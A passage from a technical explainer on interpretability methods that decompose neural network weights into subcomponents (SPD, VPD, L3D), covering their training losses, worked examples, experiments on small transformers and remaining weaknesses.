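*A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* reports a related problem with Shapley values, which rate redundant parameters too highly because they average over every order in which the parameters can be added. It proposes measuring how quickly a parameter's contribution shrinks as others are added. B contributes 0.48 on its own but only 0.018 once A is present.

Completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the total change in output, causes a different mistake. The closed ReLU outputs 0 whether both components are present or neither is, so their scores must be equal and opposite, and squaring makes them tie. Integrated gradients on the shared path and Shapley values therefore cannot single out the suppressing component.

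Scoring the components again after each choice avoids some of these errors. *Greedy PIG* (2023) does this for input features, which integrated gradients would otherwise choose all at once. In the sigmoid example, a greedy method would choose A first, then correctly choose C, which would add 0.1, over B, which would add only 0.018. With exact measurements, choosing 205 subcomponents from about 10,000 this way would take around 2 million forward passes for a single token position. A greedy method would also miss components that work only in combination, such as a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, because adding either one alone changes nothing.

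We could also test whole sets of components instead of scoring them individually. In the closed ReLU, removing both components leaves the output at 0, so the test misses the mistake. But if we remove each rejected component with a probability of one half, there is a one in four chance that we remove the −5 and keep the 3, which raises the output from 0 to 3. Ten such tests would detect the mistake 94% of the time. They would require ten forward passes and wouldn't identify which component top-k should have kept.

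## What do newer methods use instead?

Testing random sets of components is more reliable than ranking individual scores, but repeating the tests for every input would be slow. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which followed APD in June 2025, makes the tests part of training. It uses small networks to predict how far each component can be removed on an input, and tests those predictions with random removals.

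### One training step of SPD

In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents $UV^\top$. There can be more of these than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can separate mechanisms that share neurons. Each one needs only two vectors, so it takes far less memory than an APD component. SPD then repeats these steps:

1. Run the target network and record its output and the activations $\varphi$ entering each matrix.
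2. Feed $V\cdot\varphi$ into a small network belonging to that subcomponent, which outputs its causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1.
3. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and set its mask to $m = g + (1-g)\,r$.
4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add them up, and run the network with the result as its weights.
5. Calculate a loss, and adjust the subcomponents and the small networks to lower it.

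The mask can be anything from $g$ to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and fully removed. Writing $P_c$ for a subcomponent with zeros in all the other matrices, the loss for one input is essentially

$$\Big\|\theta^*-\sum_c P_c\Big\|^2+\beta_1\,D\Big(f(x,\theta^*),\,f\big(x,\textstyle\sum_c m_cP_c\big)\Big)+\beta_2\sum_c g_c(x)^p$$

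The first term is the same faithfulness requirement as in APD. The second penalises masks that change the output, and the third penalises high importances. Without the third term, the small networks could avoid all errors by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues also add a less noisy version of the second term, which masks one matrix at a time.

SPD therefore doesn't need a gradient score. During training, the error raises a subcomponent's importance if partly removing it damages the output, and the penalty lowers its importance if the removal does no harm. Training still uses gradients, but it computes them from errors measured with random amounts of the subcomponents removed, rather than only at the point where every subcomponent is fully on.

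The researcher also doesn't choose k, but instead chooses the penalty weight $\beta_2$, which sets how much output error to accept in exchange for lowering a subcomponent's importance. The number of important subcomponents can differ between inputs, and a high count on one input doesn't leave fewer for the others, as it would with a batch-wide cut-off.

The exponent $p$ also matters less than it did in APD's early $L_p$ version. In that version, splitting one score into a hundred small ones lowered the penalty if $p$ was above 1. In SPD, splitting a necessary subcomponent in two produces two necessary ones, so the penalty roughly doubles. Bushnaq and colleagues used $p=2$ for most of their toy networks.

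### The closed ReLU again

When two components contributed 3 and −5 to a ReLU, gradient attribution gave both a score of 0, although the −5 was keeping the ReLU's output at 0. To see what SPD would do, suppose the contributions are fixed and training can set the two importances freely.

If both importances are 0, the neuron's input is $3m_1-5m_2$, with both masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The input is positive in 30% of draws and the average squared error is 0.45, so sampling random masks quickly reveals the mistake. Raising the first component's importance increases the error, because more of the positive term remains. Raising the second component's importance to 0.6 removes the error, because $3m_1-5m_2$ can then never be positive. SPD should therefore learn an importance of 0 for the first component and nearly 0.6 for the second, so up to about 40% of the second component can safely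 be removed.

SPD also penalises made-up components that APD allowed. With inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), APD's loss could not distinguish the sensible decomposition (−2, 0) and (0, 3) from one that splits the first part into (3, 0) and (−5, 0). In SPD, the −5 needs an importance of about 0.6 on the first input to keep the gate closed, while the −2 needs none. The penalty so favours the sensible decomposition, even if both inputs never occur together.

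The penalty also introduces a small error. With $p=1$ and a penalty weight of 0.01, the loss is lowest when the −5 has an importance of 0.53 instead of 0.6. If the masks are 1 and 0.53, the neuron outputs 0.35 instead of 0. But fewer than 1% of random draws open the gate, so the average squared error is only about 0.0002. Random masks therefore do little to correct rare mistakes, although they are good at finding large ones.

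### SPD on small transformers

SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in toy networks more accurately than APD, but those networks had no attention layers. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*.

Christensen and Smith first had to change how SPD predicts importance. In the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for what follows "manager". Small networks that look at one token at a time can't make this distinction if the two tokens have the same activations, so they added a small attention layer that lets the predictor use information from other tokens.

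The first test used a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. A special token appears once at a random place in the text and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance. Attention first copies information about the special token to the position after it. The final position then uses this information to find that position and copy the identity of its token.

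SPD found this circuit, using one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. It used 11 in the second value matrix, of which about five were active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

They then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active subcomponents. One of them responds to "Woods", and suppressing its direction made "golf" much less likely but had little effect on the basketball sentence. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked about famous golfers.

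The count of 96 probably understates what the model uses. If an attention head has no active query and key subcomponents, all its scores are zero, and the softmax spreads attention evenly over the tokens. The head still affects the output, so Christensen and Smith don't compare their count with counts from pruning methods.

Using so little data causes a bigger problem, because the sentences don't constrain what the subcomponents do elsewhere. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tried a similar decomposition on two lines of Python code. The decomposition reproduced the model's output on those lines, but removing any of its subcomponents had large side effects on other text.

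### Choosing the masks adversarially

Random masks become less informative as the number of subcomponents grows. In the earlier example of a thousand idle components, if half push the output up and half push it down, uniform random masks typically shift it by only about 0.09, while the worst possible masks shift it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained decompositions on random masks alone, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the output worse than random guessing. VPD, released in spring 2026, adds a loss term for these cases. It uses gradient ascent to choose masks, still between $g$ and 1, that increase the divergence from the target's output.

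In the closed ReLU example, the worst permitted masks are 1 for the first component and $g$ for the second. Training against these masks with the same penalty weight raises the second component's importance from 0.53 to almost exactly 0.6. However, a gradient-based adversary can get stuck if it starts where the gate is closed, because the slope there is zero. VPD also keeps the random masks, 30% of which open this gate when both importances are 0.

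An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, because it could exploit the noise from idle components on a single input. Bushnaq and colleagues want it to find faults that affect many inputs, so in evaluation it has to use the same settings for every text in the batch. In training, the settings carry over from batch to batch, with three updates per batch, so they can't be tuned to one text.

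VPD makes three other changes:

- Whatever the subcomponents leave out of a weight matrix becomes a residual component with an importance fixed at 0. The adversary can remove it, so the model's behaviour can't depend on it.
- An extra penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. A rank-one subcomponent can combine two unrelated circuits, and this penalty encourages training to separate them. With importances of 0 or 1, one subcomponent used on 200 tokens costs about 15% more than two used on 100 each.
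- One large transformer replaces the separate small networks that predict importance. It reads the activations entering every matrix and can look both ways along the text. The dimensions in the paper imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it was used to decompose.

### What VPD found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four-layer language model from the earlier examples, which has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. An average of 205 had an importance above 0 at each token position. Of these, 92 were in the last layer and only 19 in the second, a difference that no one had to specify in advance.

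They measured how well different versions of the decomposed model predict text, using a loss where lower is better. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the target model had used when it had the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength, no residual | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
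| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last version corresponds to APD's sparse forward pass. It does worse than random masks, partly because VPD never trains on it. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately leave it out of training because including it would make almost perfect reconstruction trivial without showing that the decomposition captures more of what the target model computes.

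For a given number of active parts, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders that use batch top-k. That comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's activations. When the researchers matched the objectives, VPD no longer did better everywhere, though it depended less on the choice of training objective.

The researchers also edited the model through a single subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons. Changing the direction it writes to made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task they expected to suit VPD. The result shows that editing a subcomponent can be useful, but not that it works better than ordinary fine-tuning.

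### Six subcomponents or 150

The experiment most relevant to top-k selection uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and searched for a small set of them that would still predict "her". They tried three ways of testing a set during the search, then ran the resulting sets under different masks.

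| Test used in the search | Subcomponents | "Her" with the set alone | "Her" with random masks | "Her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set alone | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random masks | 14 | not given | not given | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are an appealing but incomplete explanation. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female forward to "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. They also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". However, they do not suppress the parts of the network that would predict other words. Running the six alone removes those parts too, so the missing suppression has no visible effect and the set gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does.

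Any selection checked only by running the kept parts is open to the same mistake, including one checked by APD's sparse forward pass. APD compares the whole output, so it would penalise a set for being more confident than the target, but it still tests only one corner of the cube. In their post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say the result casts some doubt on most existing methods for finding subnetworks, including those that use random replacements but no adversary.

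The adversary is arguably unfair here. The search concerned a single prompt, so sharing masks across a batch couldn't prevent the adversary from exploiting noise specific to that prompt. Some of the 150 subcomponents may be there only to withstand this, so the size of the larger set is weaker evidence than the failure of the smaller one.

A second experiment gives evidence that doesn't depend on an adversary. On the text "< u , v", the target model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547. A search with adversarial masks kept 158 subcomponents, including five in the output matrix of the second attention layer. Removing those five from the full model at the final position cut the probability to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the kept set alone, removing the same five left the probability at almost 1. Tests on the kept set alone can therefore miss subcomponents that matter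 in the full model.

### Where the newer methods can fail

The researcher still has to choose the penalty weight. If inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output, any weight slightly above zero would work, but real networks have interference. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and checking whether the chosen weight recovers it. This is more practical than guessing k, although a weight that recovers the inserted mechanism may not suit the others.

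Causal importance is also a prediction, and it can be wrong. In the 67-million-parameter model, stronger adversaries found increasingly damaging masks among the removals that the predictor had judged harmless:

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, giving every token the same probability would give a divergence of at most about 10.8. A hard enough search therefore finds cases where the decomposition badly fails the strict definition of "inactive". Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

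A function that clamps importances between 0 and 1 is flat outside that range, which can stop training from reviving a subcomponent whose importance has fallen to 0. SPD avoided this with a "leaky" version that had a slight slope below 0, but this allowed importances to become slightly negative. VPD corrects this by keeping the value at exactly 0 and letting through only gradients that would raise it.

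The corrected clamping affects the dispute over the output matrix in the compressed computation network because it removed most of the splitting that SPD had produced at high penalty weights. SPD's other answer, a single mechanism of rank 50, therefore depends less on the choice of penalty weight than it first seemed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that redundancy remains a problem. In the earlier sigmoid example, SPD can give A a high importance and B an importance of 0, which leaves out a mechanism the network has. The result can also depend on the random seed. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with a different seed, the best-matching subcomponents had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5.

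A commenter on the announcement worried that VPD depends on each subcomponent mattering on only a few tokens, when the most important circuits might be active much more often. The reply was that VPD can find such circuits. For example, it found two subcomponents, important almost everywhere, that capture general attention to the previous token. But it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that are all used at every position.

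Outside criticism of VPD has focused on scale. Cao and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that VPD's components are uninterpretable in larger models and work poorly for editing them. They were proposing a competing method, but VPD's published full decomposition does cover only a four-layer model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute needed for scaling by decomposing only the mechanisms used on chosen text. Their method also trains on ordinary text, where a residual component stays fully on and handles everything else. On the chosen text, an adversary can remove that residual, so the subcomponents must perform the computation without it. Decomposing the four-layer model's handling of CSS, the language that styles web pages, took about 7% of the compute used for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents.

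They also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, using the lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 248 subcomponents. Swapping the writing directions of selected pairs made the model complete each line with the other's abbreviation, "pd" or "np", with little effect on most other text. This is better evidence than a low reconstruction error because training had not optimised for the swap. It shows that precise edits are possible in a somewhat larger model, but short memorised phrases are an easy case.

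### Where gradients and top-k survive

VPD still uses gradient attributions to trace how one important subcomponent affects another. If $a_{c'}$ is the earlier subcomponent's response to its input and $a_c$ the later one's, the strength of the link is

$$\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

The star means the gradient can't pass through any other subcomponent, so the formula measures only the direct effect. Multiplying by the importance $g_{c'}$ removes links from subcomponents that don't matter on this input.

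These attributions have the same weakness as APD's scores. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the attributions systematically underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax. But the consequences are less serious because the subcomponents have already been selected. A bad estimate can hide a connection in a circuit diagram, whereas in APD it can make training change the wrong component. Researchers can also check a connection directly. In the princess example, the subcomponent with the strongest link to "her" was in the last attention layer, and removing that subcomponent from the target model changed the top prediction to "his".

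Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman and colleagues published between APD and SPD, still uses gradients and top-k, but for a different purpose. For each input, it takes the gradient of the output's divergence from a random reference output, as described earlier. It learns a set of directions in weight space, calculates how strongly each contributes to that gradient, keeps the strongest across the batch, and tries to rebuild the gradient from them.

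L3D is used to explain the gradient itself, rather than to estimate the effect of removing a component. Saturation and double counting therefore don't make its training target wrong. They matter when someone interprets the directions as mechanisms, because a small weight change along a direction may affect the output differently from a large one. L3D's directions also don't have to add up to the network's weights, so there is no natural amount of each one to remove.

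Chrisman and colleagues tested this on a network with four hidden layers that squares each of its five inputs. Moving the weights along one of L3D's directions mainly changed the output for the matching input, even when the move was fairly large. Very large moves also began to affect other outputs, but much less.

Choosing k was still a problem. They kept 10% of the direction strengths in every experiment, which with five directions averages half a direction per input. The error in the rebuilt gradients was 32%, and they acknowledge that k should have been at least twice as high. In one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories, the error was 40% with 100 directions, although many of the directions seemed to correspond to recognisable phrases or bits of grammar.

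Chrisman and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that local gradients work as well as they do. They suspect this is because large networks have more parameters than they need, so the output changes smoothly over a wide region around the trained weights. They don't know whether this holds for every circuit, and a different training algorithm might produce networks where it doesn't.
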